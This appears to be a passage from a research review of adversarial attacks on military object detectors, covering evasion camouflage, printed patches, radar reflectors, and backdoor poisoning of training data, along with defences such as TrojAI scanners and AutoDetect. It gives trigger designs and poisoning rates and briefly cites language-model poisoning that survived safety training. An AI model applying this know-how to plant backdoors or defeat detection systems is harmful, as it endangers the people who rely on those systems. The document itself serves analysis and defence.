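R-PGA's figures for ordinary paint are low partly because its test includes views from directly overhead, where detectors miss many cars anyway. The pattern transfers much better than most printed shirts did, at least on a screen. Results varied among transformer-based detectors, with the two DETR models among the easiest to fool and PVT harder. DINO and GLIP, which Lou and colleagues call vision foundation models, still found the car most of the time (AP 74.2 and 67.5), though the paper describes the pattern as "effectively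 compromising" them.

### Patterns meant to look plausible

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, try to hide vehicles from detectors without the bright mosaics that people easily spot. They use an image generator to repaint the vehicle in an existing photograph. The team includes researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army's research laboratory, which funded the work. They first train the generator to give the vehicle the look of a reference area while preserving the vehicle's own pattern of light and dark, which carries much of its shape. Then they train the generator further to make a detector classify the vehicle as background.

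The reference can be the ground around the vehicle or something common in that type of scene. Fang and colleagues added the second option because a moving vehicle would need constant repainting to match the ground beneath it. This option leads to some odd choices, such as painting cars in a car park to look like trees.

On aerial photographs from New Zealand, Faster R-CNN's average precision (AP) fell from 98.3 to 18.3 when the cars matched their surroundings and to 27.5 when they matched the scene type. On vehicles in COCO, which here include boats and aircraft, it fell from 85.6 to 15.0 and 16.6, respectively. The edits also transferred to other models. YOLOv8's AP on the aerial photographs fell from 95.4 to 19.3, averaged over both kinds of matching. Multimodal language models' accuracy in saying whether a vehicle was present fell from 96.3% to 10.7%. Since the edits weren't designed against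 those models, they may have removed evidence of a car that any viewer would use, as ordinary camouflage does.

The human study asked participants which of three methods best matched the reference area, and they chose this method in 53.1% of cases for surroundings and 85.3% for scene types. The study didn't ask them to find a vehicle, so it is unknown whether people would miss the vehicles. The method also edits each photograph separately, from a single viewpoint, so the paint it proposes for a car's left side may not fit the paint it proposes for the front. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model 3D shape, material or changes of viewpoint.

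*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, stays closer to military practice by fixing the colours in advance. A Voronoi diagram divides a surface into cells, each containing the points nearest to one seed. The search moves only the seeds, 256 of them, which produces angular patches like those of splinter camouflage. With sharp borders, a slight move of a seed would leave almost every pixel unchanged and give the search no gradient. The method therefore mixes the seed colours at each pixel, giving seed i the weight

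wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ / τ) / Σₖ exp(−dₖ / τ)

where dᵢ is the distance to the seed. A small τ makes the nearest seed dominate.

The tests used only digital images of people. Unoptimised Voronoi patterns in the same colours served as the control. On rendered people, YOLOv10's average precision (AP) was between 59 and 70 with the control patterns and between 26 and 29 with the optimised ones. Across YOLO versions 9 to 12, the mean drop was about 37 points, but it was only 18 for the largest YOLOv9 model.

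Swapping the whole colour palette removed nearly all of the effect, even though the shapes stayed the same. Changing one colour reduced the effect by up to 17 points. Paint on vehicles fades, and dust or mud shifts every colour at once. If vehicle patterns depend on their colours in the same way, a field unit would have to match the paint closely and keep it clean.

### Toy cars and full-size vehicles

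Suryanto and colleagues 3D-printed two Tesla Model 3 cars at one-tenth scale, one with ordinary paint and one with the DTA pattern, and photographed them from eight directions in ten places. On EfficientDet-D0, the detector used to compute the pattern, AP was 94 for the ordinary car and 34 for the patterned one. On YOLOv4, which they hadn't used to compute the pattern, AP was 96 for the ordinary car and 61 for the patterned one. They didn't print a car with random colours, so the test can't show how much of the drop came from the computed pattern and how much would come from any busy mosaic, which had a large effect in their simulator.

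Lou and colleagues compared more patterns by putting printed stickers on a 1:24 scale model of an Audi Q5 and taking about 1,200 pictures of each version. All figures are average precision (AP) on YOLOv3, the known detector.

| Pattern | Simulator | Toy, normal light | Toy, strong light | Toy, low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.5 | 91.3 | 90.9 | 91.7 |
| DTA | 34.6 | 80.4 | 78.7 | 90.7 |
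| ACTIVE | 19.3 | 24.3 | 34.7 | 39.6 |
| RAUCA's successor (2025) | 11.2 | 22.1 | 36.1 | 45.3 |
| Gradient calibration | 12.1 | 23.5 | 63.5 | 81.5 |
| R-PGA | 2.3 | 18.5 | 30.3 | 36.4 |

In the test with real stickers and a real camera, the gradient calibration pattern performed nearly as well as the best pattern in normal light but almost stopped working in low light. In the simulator used in its own paper, it had reduced AP to 1.86 at night. Three researchers worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the difference.

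Progress since 2023 also looks smaller in tests on a toy vehicle than in digital tests. Lou and colleagues call RAUCA's successor the best competitor and claim a 6.1-point lead over it. But by their own averages, ACTIVE did slightly better than that successor, so their lead over the best earlier method is 4.4 points.

Testing on scale models makes the patterns look more effective in several ways. A camera 20 to 50 centimetres from a 1:24 model is equivalent to one about 5 to 12 metres from a real car. Drones and street cameras are often much farther away, and haze, vibration and video compression degrade their images. Lou and colleagues also took their pictures from 30 and 60 degrees above the horizontal, which hides much of the tyres. Liang and colleagues, who used 1:24 models of another Audi, found that their pattern was weaker from low angles, as in the simulator. It worked better as the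 camera moved away, which they attribute partly to the detector performing worse at a distance and partly to the tyres being less visible.

Neither team lists mud among its conditions. A fair test would also need a muddy car in ordinary paint, because dirt alone may hide a vehicle from a detector trained on clean ones. Dirt might also make the pattern more or less effective. Fang and colleagues projected their edits onto 3D-printed models and report a clear drop in the detector's confidence, but a projector adds light and can't show how paint weathers.

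All four of these physical tests used scale models. Swearingen wrapped a full-size Toyota, but his demonstration had no baseline. Researchers have also run trials on military imagery. Striped trucks have appeared in Ukraine, where vehicles are large, dirty and often far from the camera.

### One frame and a whole encounter

A camera rarely takes just one picture of a passing vehicle. Suppose a pattern makes the detector miss a vehicle in 80% of frames. If ten frames were independent, the chance of missing it in all of them would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, leaving an 89% chance of at least one detection. Even a pattern that works in 95% of frames would fail at least once in ten frames about 40% of the time. (These are miss rates. An AP of 20 doesn't mean that the detector finds the vehicle in 20% of frames.)

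Real frames aren't independent. Two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same angle, light and background, so if the detector misses the vehicle in one, it will probably miss it in the other. The clusters of failures that Lou and colleagues found strengthen this dependence, because frames from a bad angle tend to fail together.

Protection that varies with viewing direction can help or hurt the attacker, depending on how the camera moves. In an extreme case, the detector always finds the vehicle from one 72-degree sector, a fifth of the circle, and never from the rest. Averaged over all directions, it misses the vehicle in 80% of frames. A fixed camera that views a parked vehicle from a random direction has a 20% chance of detecting it, however many frames it takes. A drone that circles the vehicle is certain to detect it.

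Clustering hurts the attacker more if the software ignores isolated detections. Suppose it filters out false alarms by reporting a vehicle only after three detections in a row. With independent frames and a 20% detection rate, ten frames contain such a run only about 5% of the time, so the filter would usually protect the pattern. But if the failures are concentrated in one sector, a drone crossing that sector gets a long run of detections, and the software reports the vehicle.

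An attacker who knows which side of the vehicle the pattern hides poorly can park with that side against a wall, but can't keep it covered while driving. R-PGA's search for the views where the pattern works worst is meant to remove this weak side. The published toy-car results are averages over all angles, so they don't show how many frames in a row a passing camera would still detect the car.

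## How governments came to treat these attacks as a security threat, 2019 to 2026

In August 2019, Marcus Comiter warned in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, that attacks on AI were a new kind of security problem. Most cyberattacks exploit mistakes in code that programmers can correct, but attacks on AI exploit the way models learn, often leaving no mistake to fix. An attacker may need only a physical object, such as tape on a stop sign. Comiter named the military and the police among the most exposed users and wanted them to assess the risk before adopting an AI system.

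US agencies were already working on these attacks by 2019. The National Academies' *Adversarial Attacks* (2019) comes from the proceedings of a workshop held under the academies' board for intelligence matters. In February 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which aimed to find defences against broad classes of attack, because earlier defences tended to stop only the attacks they were designed for. The teams tested defences in shared scenarios, and the programme's public tools include Armory, a testbed, and APRICOT, a collection of about 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. In 2025 DARPA announced SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), which aims to build a team that attacks the military's own AI-enabled ground and air systems by physical, cyber and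 electronic means.

NIST gave the field a common vocabulary. The March 2025 edition of its taxonomy sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goal, access, and knowledge. For models such as detectors, it separates evasion and poisoning from privacy attacks, which extract information about the model or its training data.

### TrojAI and the search for planted triggers

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a buyer much like the customer in *BadNets*, who receives a finished model and cannot inspect the training data. The research teams had to write software that estimates whether such a model contains a backdoor. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme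 to more kinds of AI and to removing backdoors.

NIST ran the tests in rounds. The test teams trained 19,264 models in total. About half had backdoors, and 918 were object detectors. Each research team could practise on a public set of models before submitting its scanner. NIST then ran the scanner on hidden models, on machines without internet access, so nobody could inspect those models by hand or assist the scanner.

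Two methods for detecting backdoors emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but was much less effective on large models than on small ones. Trigger inversion, used by Neural Cleanse, searches for an input change that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the more successful method, though it needs far more computation. A scanner built for one kind of model often failed on another, and no method could guarantee that it had removed a backdoor completely.

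False alarms were a persistent problem. A model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may use grass to identify cows, and a scanner can wrongly flag this shortcut as a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans" and point out that an attacker may be able to exploit them too.

The tests may also have made backdoors look easier to find than they are. In one round for language models, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time for a model to be included. An attacker who gets many chances could use a less reliable one. The four best scanners ranked that round's official models without error, but on a small set with weaker backdoors, the worst of the four did about as well as random guessing. In an earlier round for question-answering models, weaker backdoors hardly lowered the scanners' scores.

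Reese and colleagues say that hidden triggers are not currently seen outside research. They tried TrojAI's methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is only weak evidence that no such attacks exist, because the scanners often did poorly on models unlike those they were tuned for.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which helped test the TrojAI scanners, also studied attacks directly. *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* (Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues, 2021) reports that an APL team planted a backdoor in a common object detector and developed a way to measure what makes a printed patch succeed. *Patch Attack Invariance* (Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina, 2021) tests how patches perform as their position and angle relative to the camera change, and proposes averaging the success rate over many positions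 and angles. If a patch works 90% of the time when it faces the camera, 50% at a moderate tilt and 10% at a steep one, the average is 50%, well below the head-on figure. In an APL press release, Mike Wolmetz, who manages the laboratory's research on human and machine intelligence, called backdoors "a very asymmetric problem" because they are easy to insert and often impossible to detect.

### Where tampering could enter a military detector

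Suppose an army wants a detector that finds enemy trucks in drone footage. The army has few pictures of these trucks, so its contractor starts with public photographs. Anyone who can add pictures to the contractor's sources can add poisoned ones.

Somebody then has to draw a box around each truck, and the contractor may send this work to an outside firm. Reese and colleagues describe "semantic backdoors", in which the trigger is something already in some of the pictures, such as a red car, and the attacker changes only the labels. A dishonest worker at that firm could create one by leaving out the box on every truck with a certain roof rack.

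To save time and data, the contractor will probably adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Reese and colleagues cite BadEncoder, an attack that plants a backdoor in a general image model so that systems built on that model inherit it. They also cite PoisonGPT, a demonstration that relied on people mistaking a tampered model's publisher for a trusted one with a similar name. Criminals already use public repositories to spread models containing ordinary malicious code, which differs from a backdoor in the sense used here but reaches victims by the same route.

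After the detector enters service, the army may retrain it on footage from its own drones. The enemy partly controls what those drones film, so it could corrupt the training data without access to any computer. If the people labeling the footage miss a camouflaged truck, the retrained detector may learn to treat it as background, as the detectors in the *Dangerous Cloak* experiment did with people in the blue T-shirt.

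Updates give attackers another opportunity, because each new version of the model passes through servers and people before it reaches the drones. Researchers at the security company Wiz found flaws in Hugging Face, a large model repository, that gave them unauthorised access to private models. Reuters cited a Chinese news report that an intern at ByteDance had sabotaged the training of a model. An insider or intruder could tamper with the training process itself, which some of the stronger backdoors in detectors require, and would have much more control than someone who can only post pictures online.

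### The $60 estimate and what followed

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that an attacker could have spent $60 to gain control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the public dataset's roughly 400 million images. Publishers of very large image datasets often distribute only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. Some of the sites' domain names later expire, and an attacker who buys one controls what users download from every listed address on that domain.

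The $60 covers only the domain names, and the estimate does not show how the pictures would affect a truck detector. LAION pairs images with captions and has no bounding boxes, so the pictures would most likely affect a detector through a general image model trained on LAION. Poisoning about 0.01% of the training data was enough for the sunglasses backdoor in face recognition, but the *BadDet* attacks on detectors poisoned a far larger share.

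Publishers can block this trick by listing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file, for each picture. Software can then reject any picture that has changed since the list was made, but this doesn't help with pictures that someone poisoned earlier.

Reese and colleagues cite a later study of language models in which poisoning 0.1% of the initial training text produced effects that survived safety training for three of four attack goals. For the simplest goal, making the model useless, 0.001% was enough. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes attempts outside the laboratory by the Russian-linked Pravda Network, which placed manipulated content in open sources, including Wikipedia, where AI developers may collect it. However, placing propaganda in text is very different from hiding a trigger in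 a vision system that detects trucks.

### What has to go right for the attacker

An attack works in the field only if four conditions hold: the attacker has access to the model or its training, or has a pattern that transfers well; the attack survives retraining; the camera resolves the pattern; and no person or other sensor corrects the mistake. If each condition held 60% of the time, independently of the others, the attack would work about 13% of the time.

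*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* examined these obstacles in 2022. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues wrote it at RAND, a research organisation that works for the US military. They imagined US forces using cameras, radar and intercepted signals to find a valuable vehicle that an enemy wanted to hide.

Researchers used the gradient sign method against a small image classifier to measure how much inside knowledge helps an attacker. The classifier was right 73% of the time on unaltered pictures.

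| What the attacker knows | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Parameters, design and training data | 8% |
| Design and training data | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

The attack was only ten percentage points less effective when the attacker knew nothing about the system, which fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion that such attacks are difficult because they require a lot of knowledge. However, the pictures were only 32 pixels wide, and the attacker could alter every pixel. Printed patterns usually lose much more of their effectiveness when the attacker has to compute them on a different model.

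Retraining a detector can defeat an attack, as Zhang and colleagues showed in a radar test. They simulated corner reflectors, metal shapes that appear as bright spots in radar images, on top of military vehicles. The reflectors cut a detector's mean average precision (mAP) from 57% to 32%, but retraining it on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56%. However, the defender must first notice the attack, and the detector gives no alert when it misses a vehicle. Retraining on clean images may also leave a backdoor in place, as it did in some of the *BadDet* tests.

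Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep with printed patches through high desert and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet to test whether a camera can resolve a patch. They had full knowledge of the three detectors. Patches added by software had reduced detection to nearly zero. At low altitude, the printed ones disrupted the boxes the detectors drew, but they stopped working above roughly 100 feet. Some of the disruption was mild. In one example, the detector drew two boxes on the Jeep instead of one, which would still attract attention to it. The researchers show example frames but give no detection rates for the printed patches.

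A drone's camera captures less detail of a patch as the drone climbs. If a typical camera points straight down with a 60-degree field of view and records 1,920 pixels across, each pixel covers about 1.8 centimetres of ground from 30 metres (about 100 feet) and 7.2 centimetres from 120 metres. A patch half a metre wide shrinks from about 28 pixels across to 7, too few to show a detailed pattern. A four-metre vehicle is still about 55 pixels long from 120 metres, so a detector can often find it when the patch is a blur.

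Zhang and colleagues infer from this that an attacker facing distant surveillance aircraft might need patches the size of football fields. This inference applies less well to small drones, which fly much closer. Zhang and colleagues also tested separate patches, whereas adversarial camouflage can cover a whole vehicle with a coarser pattern.

They also argue that even a patch that works in 99% of frames would expose a moving vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. The figure is based on 30 frames per second and independent failures, but failures in real video tend to cluster.

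Other sensors can help, because a printed patch does not fool radar, but they are not enough if the software combines them badly. Zhang and colleagues describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, although nobody had attacked its system. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner, yet in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash its software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded her previous movements each time.

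Human review has a similar gap. JAPCC's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay from a NATO-accredited air power centre, describes human supervision as an essential safeguard. A reviewer can reject a false detection, but in RAND's scenario people check only the vehicles that the software reports, so they would never see one that it missed.

### How serious the threat is

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that simpler tricks are often cheaper and more effective. Their main evidence for the second claim comes from software that identifies speakers, which was right 82% of the time on unaltered recordings, 70% after a computed attack, 56% with added static and 32% when they slightly reduced the sampling rate. The comparison is unfair to the computed attack, which was built to fool transcription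 software. The study also leaves out decoys and poisoning, so its conclusion about risk doesn't extend to backdoors.

Ordinary unreliability may cause more failures than either kind of attack. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that military models can fail in places unlike those where they were trained or tested. For example, a targeting model that learned from forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. Similarly, in RAND's footage, one of the three detectors, trained on satellite images of towns, often labelled the Jeep a building even when no patch was present. An enemy who learns of such a weakness can exploit it without computing a pattern, so the natural trojans that TrojAI found are a problem for both reliability and security.

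Hershkovitz takes poisoning much more seriously, calling it "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". An attacker can put corrupted material where a developer will collect it, without breaking into a protected system. The defender then needs a lot of resources to find and remove it. He also worries about dormant attacks that an enemy plants in peacetime and triggers in a crisis. His four main cases are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users taught to misbehave in 2016; the manipulation of Wikipedia and LAION; the Pravda Network; and an experiment on a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner. These cases show that attackers can corrupt what models learn from, but none involves a military detector with a hidden trigger.

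Hershkovitz advises the people responsible for military and intelligence systems to assume that some poisoning will occur. He wants them to record where data came from and how it entered the system, and to hold exercises that test how analysts behave when an AI system gives plausible but unreliable answers.

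## Tests on military vehicle detectors, 2022 to 2026

Armed forces rarely publish the images they use to train detectors, so outside researchers who want to attack these detectors need substitute data. They have pasted pictures of tanks onto civilian satellite images, collected photographs from the web, and reused recordings that US defence organisations released.

### Aircraft in five photographs

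In *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, Wise and Plested (2022) looked for patches that would hide an aircraft from a detector without attracting people's attention. They objected that an earlier study of military aircraft had used garish patches so large that they extended beyond the aircraft.

The patch search combines steps that increase the detector's error with steps that move the patch's colours closer to those of the image area it covers. The colour steps use a measure of how different two colours look to the human eye. The researchers had full access to the detector, Faster R-CNN.

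| Patch on the aircraft | mAP | Colour difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99 | 0 |
| Plain white | 68.64 | 5,313 |
| Earlier conspicuous design | 7.27 | 4,347 |
| Wise and Plested's design | 6.71 | 2,855 |

Plain white accounts for about a third of the drop in mAP. The new patch was as effective as the conspicuous one, with about a third less colour difference. Hiding the patch better made it less effective. In a shorter trial that used only every fourth round to deceive the detector, the colour difference fell to 854, but mAP rose to 67.56, about the same as with plain white.

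The test used only five photographs from COCO, whose aircraft class doesn't separate fighters from airliners. Wise and Plested computed a new patch for each photograph and never printed one. The result therefore shows that such a patch exists for a known picture, but it gives little evidence of whether one would work on an aircraft that a drone films from a new angle. They measured visibility by formula and didn't ask anyone to look for the patch. They recommend testing more images and a detector whose internals the attacker doesn't know.

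### Armoured vehicles pasted onto satellite images

In the master's thesis *Adversarial attacks on object detection systems* (universities of Lviv and L'Aquila), Buhrii (2023) planted a backdoor in a YOLOv5 detector of armoured vehicles (tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and rocket launchers). Buhrii found no suitable public images, so made some by pasting 1 to 15 vehicles into each of about 1,400 civilian satellite and aerial pictures.

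The trigger was a white 10-by-10-pixel square in the middle of a vehicle, covering about 5% of its bounding box. In each poisoned training image, Buhrii put the square on half the vehicles and deleted those vehicles' boxes. The test images also had the square on half the vehicles but kept all the boxes, so that every missed vehicle would count.

| Model | Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
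| Clean | No squares | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Clean | Squares on half the vehicles | 0.915 | 0.890 |
| Poisoned | No squares | 0.995 | 0.989 |
| Poisoned | Squares on half the vehicles | 0.993 | 0.455 |

A detector that missed every marked vehicle and found nearly all the others would have a recall of about 0.495. The measured recall of 0.455 is lower, so the squares probably also hid some unmarked vehicles nearby. For the clean model, which is the baseline, recall fell by 0.10 when half the vehicles carried a square, so the square alone hid roughly a fifth of the marked ones.

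The minimum poisoning rate the attack needs is less clear. The thesis gives a rate of 10% for the model in the table, but its charts stop at 5%. With 1% of the images poisoned, recall on the marked test set was already below 0.5. Buhrii also reports that poisoning 0.2% of the images reduced the model's mAP by 10%. But the clean model also lost between 5 and 11 points on the marked images, depending on how strictly the boxes were scored, so the poison may have contributed little at that rate.

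Another of Buhrii's experiments helps explain why a few poisoned images can be enough. Leaving half of all vehicles in the training set unlabelled hardly changed the detector's performance, because those vehicles had no common feature that the detector could associate with missing labels. In the poisoned images, every unlabelled vehicle had a white square, which gave the detector such a feature.

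Because a reviewer could easily spot the squares, Buhrii also tried a red car as the trigger, placed just outside the vehicle's box. The clean model still found the vehicles as well as before, so the car did not hide them by itself. This trigger required more poisoned images than the white square. With about 5% of images poisoned, the detector missed most vehicles near the red car and gave the others lower confidence scores. Red cars are common on real roads, so they would also activate the backdoor by accident.

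The pasted images make both detection and the attack easy. Few detectors find 99% of vehicles in real satellite images. A square added by software has exactly the same pixels in training and in use, whereas a white panel on a tank's roof would look different depending on the light, the camera's height and the dirt on it.

### A pattern over the whole camera image

In 2024, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, used recordings of real military vehicles in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*. The recordings came from a public database in which seven types of Soviet military vehicle, a pickup and an SUV drive in circles at distances of 1,000 to 5,000 metres. An ordinary camera filmed the vehicles by day, and an infrared camera filmed them by day and night. The tests used distances up to 4,500 metres.

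Van Lier and colleagues' attack adds one fixed pattern to every frame after the camera has recorded it, changing no pixel by more than 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. They computed the pattern with the repeated gradient sign step used in earlier attacks, aiming to make a YOLOv3 detector report no objects.

The researchers computed a pattern from infrared daytime footage at 1,500 metres and tested it at the seven other distances. The average mAP fell from 0.55 to 0.07. It stayed at 0.55 with random noise of the same strength and fell only to 0.46 when the pattern's pixels were shuffled, so the arrangement of the pixels caused most of the drop. The researchers report a median reduction of more than 95% across distances in their abstract, but the values in their table have a median of 90% and a mean of 89%. The 100% reduction at 4,500 metres is weak evidence of the attack's strength,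 because the detector's mAP at that distance was only 0.10 before the attack.

A pattern computed on two of the vehicles worked on the other seven, but only with the camera it was computed for. The table shows the average reduction in mAP.

| Pattern computed on | Infrared, day | Infrared, night | Visible light, day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Infrared, night | 42% | 87% | 18% |
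| Visible light, day | 7% | 2% | 75% |

Each type of footage had a separately trained detector, so the low figures combine the effects of a different camera and a different model.

An attacker would need both the detector's parameters and a way to alter the video stream. The researchers suggest an insider, captured hardware or a tampered software update as possible routes. They think a successful attack could be severe but is unlikely because military systems have several layers of security. A truck driver trying to escape a drone has no such access, and the experiment does not show that a pattern painted on the truck would work at these distances. The attack can also be detected, because the pattern adds fine detail that a real lens would not record, which can make compressed files larger. A detector that suddenly reports nothing may also arouse suspicion.

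### BadDet on tanks and trucks

TNO's next study was on poisoning rather than evasion. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called MilCivVeh by collecting 1,456 images from public online sources and labeling 2,438 vehicles in them as civilian cars, military trucks or military tanks. They then used it to fine-tune YOLOv3 and YOLOv10 models that had been pretrained on general images.

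The researchers used the version of BadDet in which one trigger changes the class of every object in the image. A small, colourful patch in the top left corner was meant to make the detector label everything a military truck. They tried nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels across. The table gives the range of results over these sizes. The F1 score was measured on clean images.

| Detector | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | F1 on clean images |
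|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | – | 94.2% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3% to 28.9% | 77.4% to 86.0% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0% to 52.2% | 62.0% to 75.1% |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | – | 94.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2% to 10.0% | 87.9% to 92.2% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3% to 39.4% | 79.9% to 86.1% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1% to 49.5% | 64.6% to 76.7% |

With 30% of the images poisoned, the highest success rate against YOLOv3 was 28.9%, compared with 48.5% on COCO and 75.7% on VOC in the original BadDet tests. The highest success rate in the study, 52.2%, required poisoning 40% of the images. That model's F1 score on clean images fell from 94.2% to 71.5%, a drop that an ordinary acceptance test would reveal.

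Even the 52.2% success rate may have little to do with the patch. Liezenga and colleagues found that the detectors often misclassified clean images as military trucks at a similar or higher rate. If a detector calls 29 of 100 tanks trucks both with and without the patch, the success rate is 29%, but the patch has had no effect. The poisoned labels can cause this, because relabeling every object in 30% of the images gives the detector many ordinary tanks labeled "truck" to train on. If it fails to connect those labels with a small patch in the corner, it learns to confuse tanks and trucks in general.

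The success rates also showed no tendency to rise with patch size. A detector that had learned the trigger would probably respond better to a larger, clearer one. For YOLOv10 at 30% poisoning, the smallest patch had the highest success rate, 39.4%, and no other size exceeded 24.0%. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that the wrong labels seem to cause the errors more than the patch does. They still describe military detectors as vulnerable to BadDet, but their data support a narrower claim, that mislabelling a large part of the training set damages a detector.

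Buhrii's backdoor appeared to work with far fewer poisoned images than the TNO attack, but the detector had to learn a very different task in each. Buhrii's white square lay on the vehicle it was meant to hide, and every poisoned image also contained unmarked vehicles with their boxes intact, so the detector could learn that the square made the difference. The TNO patch lay in the top left corner of the image and had to change the class of objects elsewhere in it. Changing every object's class was also one of the harder goals in the original BadDet tests. An enemy in the field would also find it very hard to keep a patch in that corner of somebody else's camera image.

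### Looking for the patch in the training images

Liezenga and colleagues also built a check for poisoned images, which gives their paper its name. AutoDetect relies on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs reconstructs roads and trees fairly well, but makes larger errors on an artificial pattern. The check works in four steps:

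1. Reconstruct the image and measure the error at every pixel.
2. Slide a window of 25 by 25 pixels across the image and average the errors at each position.
3. Take the highest of these averages.
4. Flag the image if that value is unusually high compared with window averages from clean images.

The autoencoder was trained only on COCO images. Training it on military images didn't improve the results, which helps defenders who lack a large set of military images known to be clean. The fourth step still requires some clean images from the same field, and TNO used 99.

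To test the check, they copied every test image, added a 25-pixel-wide patch at a random position in each copy, and mixed the copies with the originals. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Method | MilCivVeh | COCO | VOC |
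|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.941 | 0.965 | 0.970 |
| PAD | 0.902 | 0.633 | 0.725 |
| PaDiM | 0.538 | 0.637 | 0.555 |

PAD finds and removes patches, and TNO adapted it to give one score per image. PaDiM comes from factory inspection, where all the images of a product look nearly the same. Three other inspection methods did no better than guessing on COCO. On the military images, AutoDetect only slightly outperforms PAD, which needs no clean images, but AutoDetect is much faster.

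AutoDetect works poorly on patches smaller than its window because it averages error over the whole window. If the error is 0.20 on a patch and 0.02 on ordinary background, a 25-pixel patch fills the window and gives an average of 0.20. A 10-pixel patch covers only 100 of the window's 625 pixels, so the average is about 0.05, and dense foliage might score higher. In the COCO tests, the score for 10-pixel patches was 0.503, no better than guessing, and shrinking the window to 10 pixels raised it only to 0.632. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches can poison a model effectively, but their highest success rate at 30% poisoning came from a 10-pixel patch. Their doubt is therefore a weak reason to ignore small patches, although that result could be a fluke.

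Real training sets also contain a far smaller share of poisoned images than this test did. On VOC, AutoDetect classified 95% of the images correctly when half of them were poisoned. Suppose it misses 5% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a set of 10,000 images with 100 poisoned, it would flag 95 poisoned images and 495 clean ones. A person could then inspect 590 images instead of 10,000, but deleting all 590 automatically would mostly remove good data.

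Liezenga and colleagues didn't test whether a detector trained without the flagged images would be free of the backdoor, and they used only digital patches. An autoencoder trained on COCO would probably not flag a trigger that looks like an everyday object, such as Buhrii's red car, because COCO contains many images of cars.

### Radar reflectors and warped radar images

Synthetic aperture radar works at night and through cloud. It combines echoes received along the path of an aircraft or satellite into an image of the ground. People find these images hard to read, so users rely heavily on software to identify vehicles in them. Most published attacks use MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten vehicle types that US military research agencies recorded in the 1990s. Each image shows one vehicle, and the model only has to classify it by type.

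In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack with corner reflectors, as RAND had done. Each reflector has three metal plates at right angles and looks bright to radar only from about a quarter of all directions. In earlier simulated attacks, the attacker was assumed to know where the radar would be. Lemeire and colleagues dropped this assumption and used four reflectors facing different ways, so that one is always visible to the radar.

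Their search looks for the arrangement Θ that does best on average over N viewing directions aₙ:

maximise over Θ: (1/N) × Σₙ L( f( O(S, aₙ) + O(R(Θ), aₙ) ), l )

O(S, aₙ) is the real radar image of the vehicle, O(R(Θ), aₙ) is the simulated image of the reflectors alone, f is the classifier, l is the true label and L is the loss. Averaging over directions serves the same purpose as it did for the turtle. Θ has only 13 numbers, which give a position and a tilt for each reflector and one angle that turns the whole set. A genetic algorithm keeps 40 candidate arrangements and improves them over 60 rounds by combining and altering the better ones.

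The classifier was right 99.6% of the time without reflectors. With four reflectors, each 30 centimetres across, it misidentified 69.1% of the images it had previously classified correctly. Reflectors with the same coverage but random positions and angles fooled it only 7.4% of the time, so bright spots alone don't explain the result. The attack succeeded 40.7% of the time with three reflectors and 82.2% with eight. It also worked on some models the attacker had not used in the search. Arrangements computed on the main classifier fooled AlexNet 76.9% of the time, though those computed on other models transferred less well.

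Any wrong vehicle type counts as a success in this test, but a tank that the software mistakes for an armoured scout car is still a military target, and four strong reflections may draw attention to it. The simulation adds the reflectors' image to the vehicle's image, which leaves out signals that bounce between the two. The strength of the reflections is assumed, because MSTAR doesn't record absolute signal levels. Retraining may make the attack less effective, as it did in RAND's simulation.

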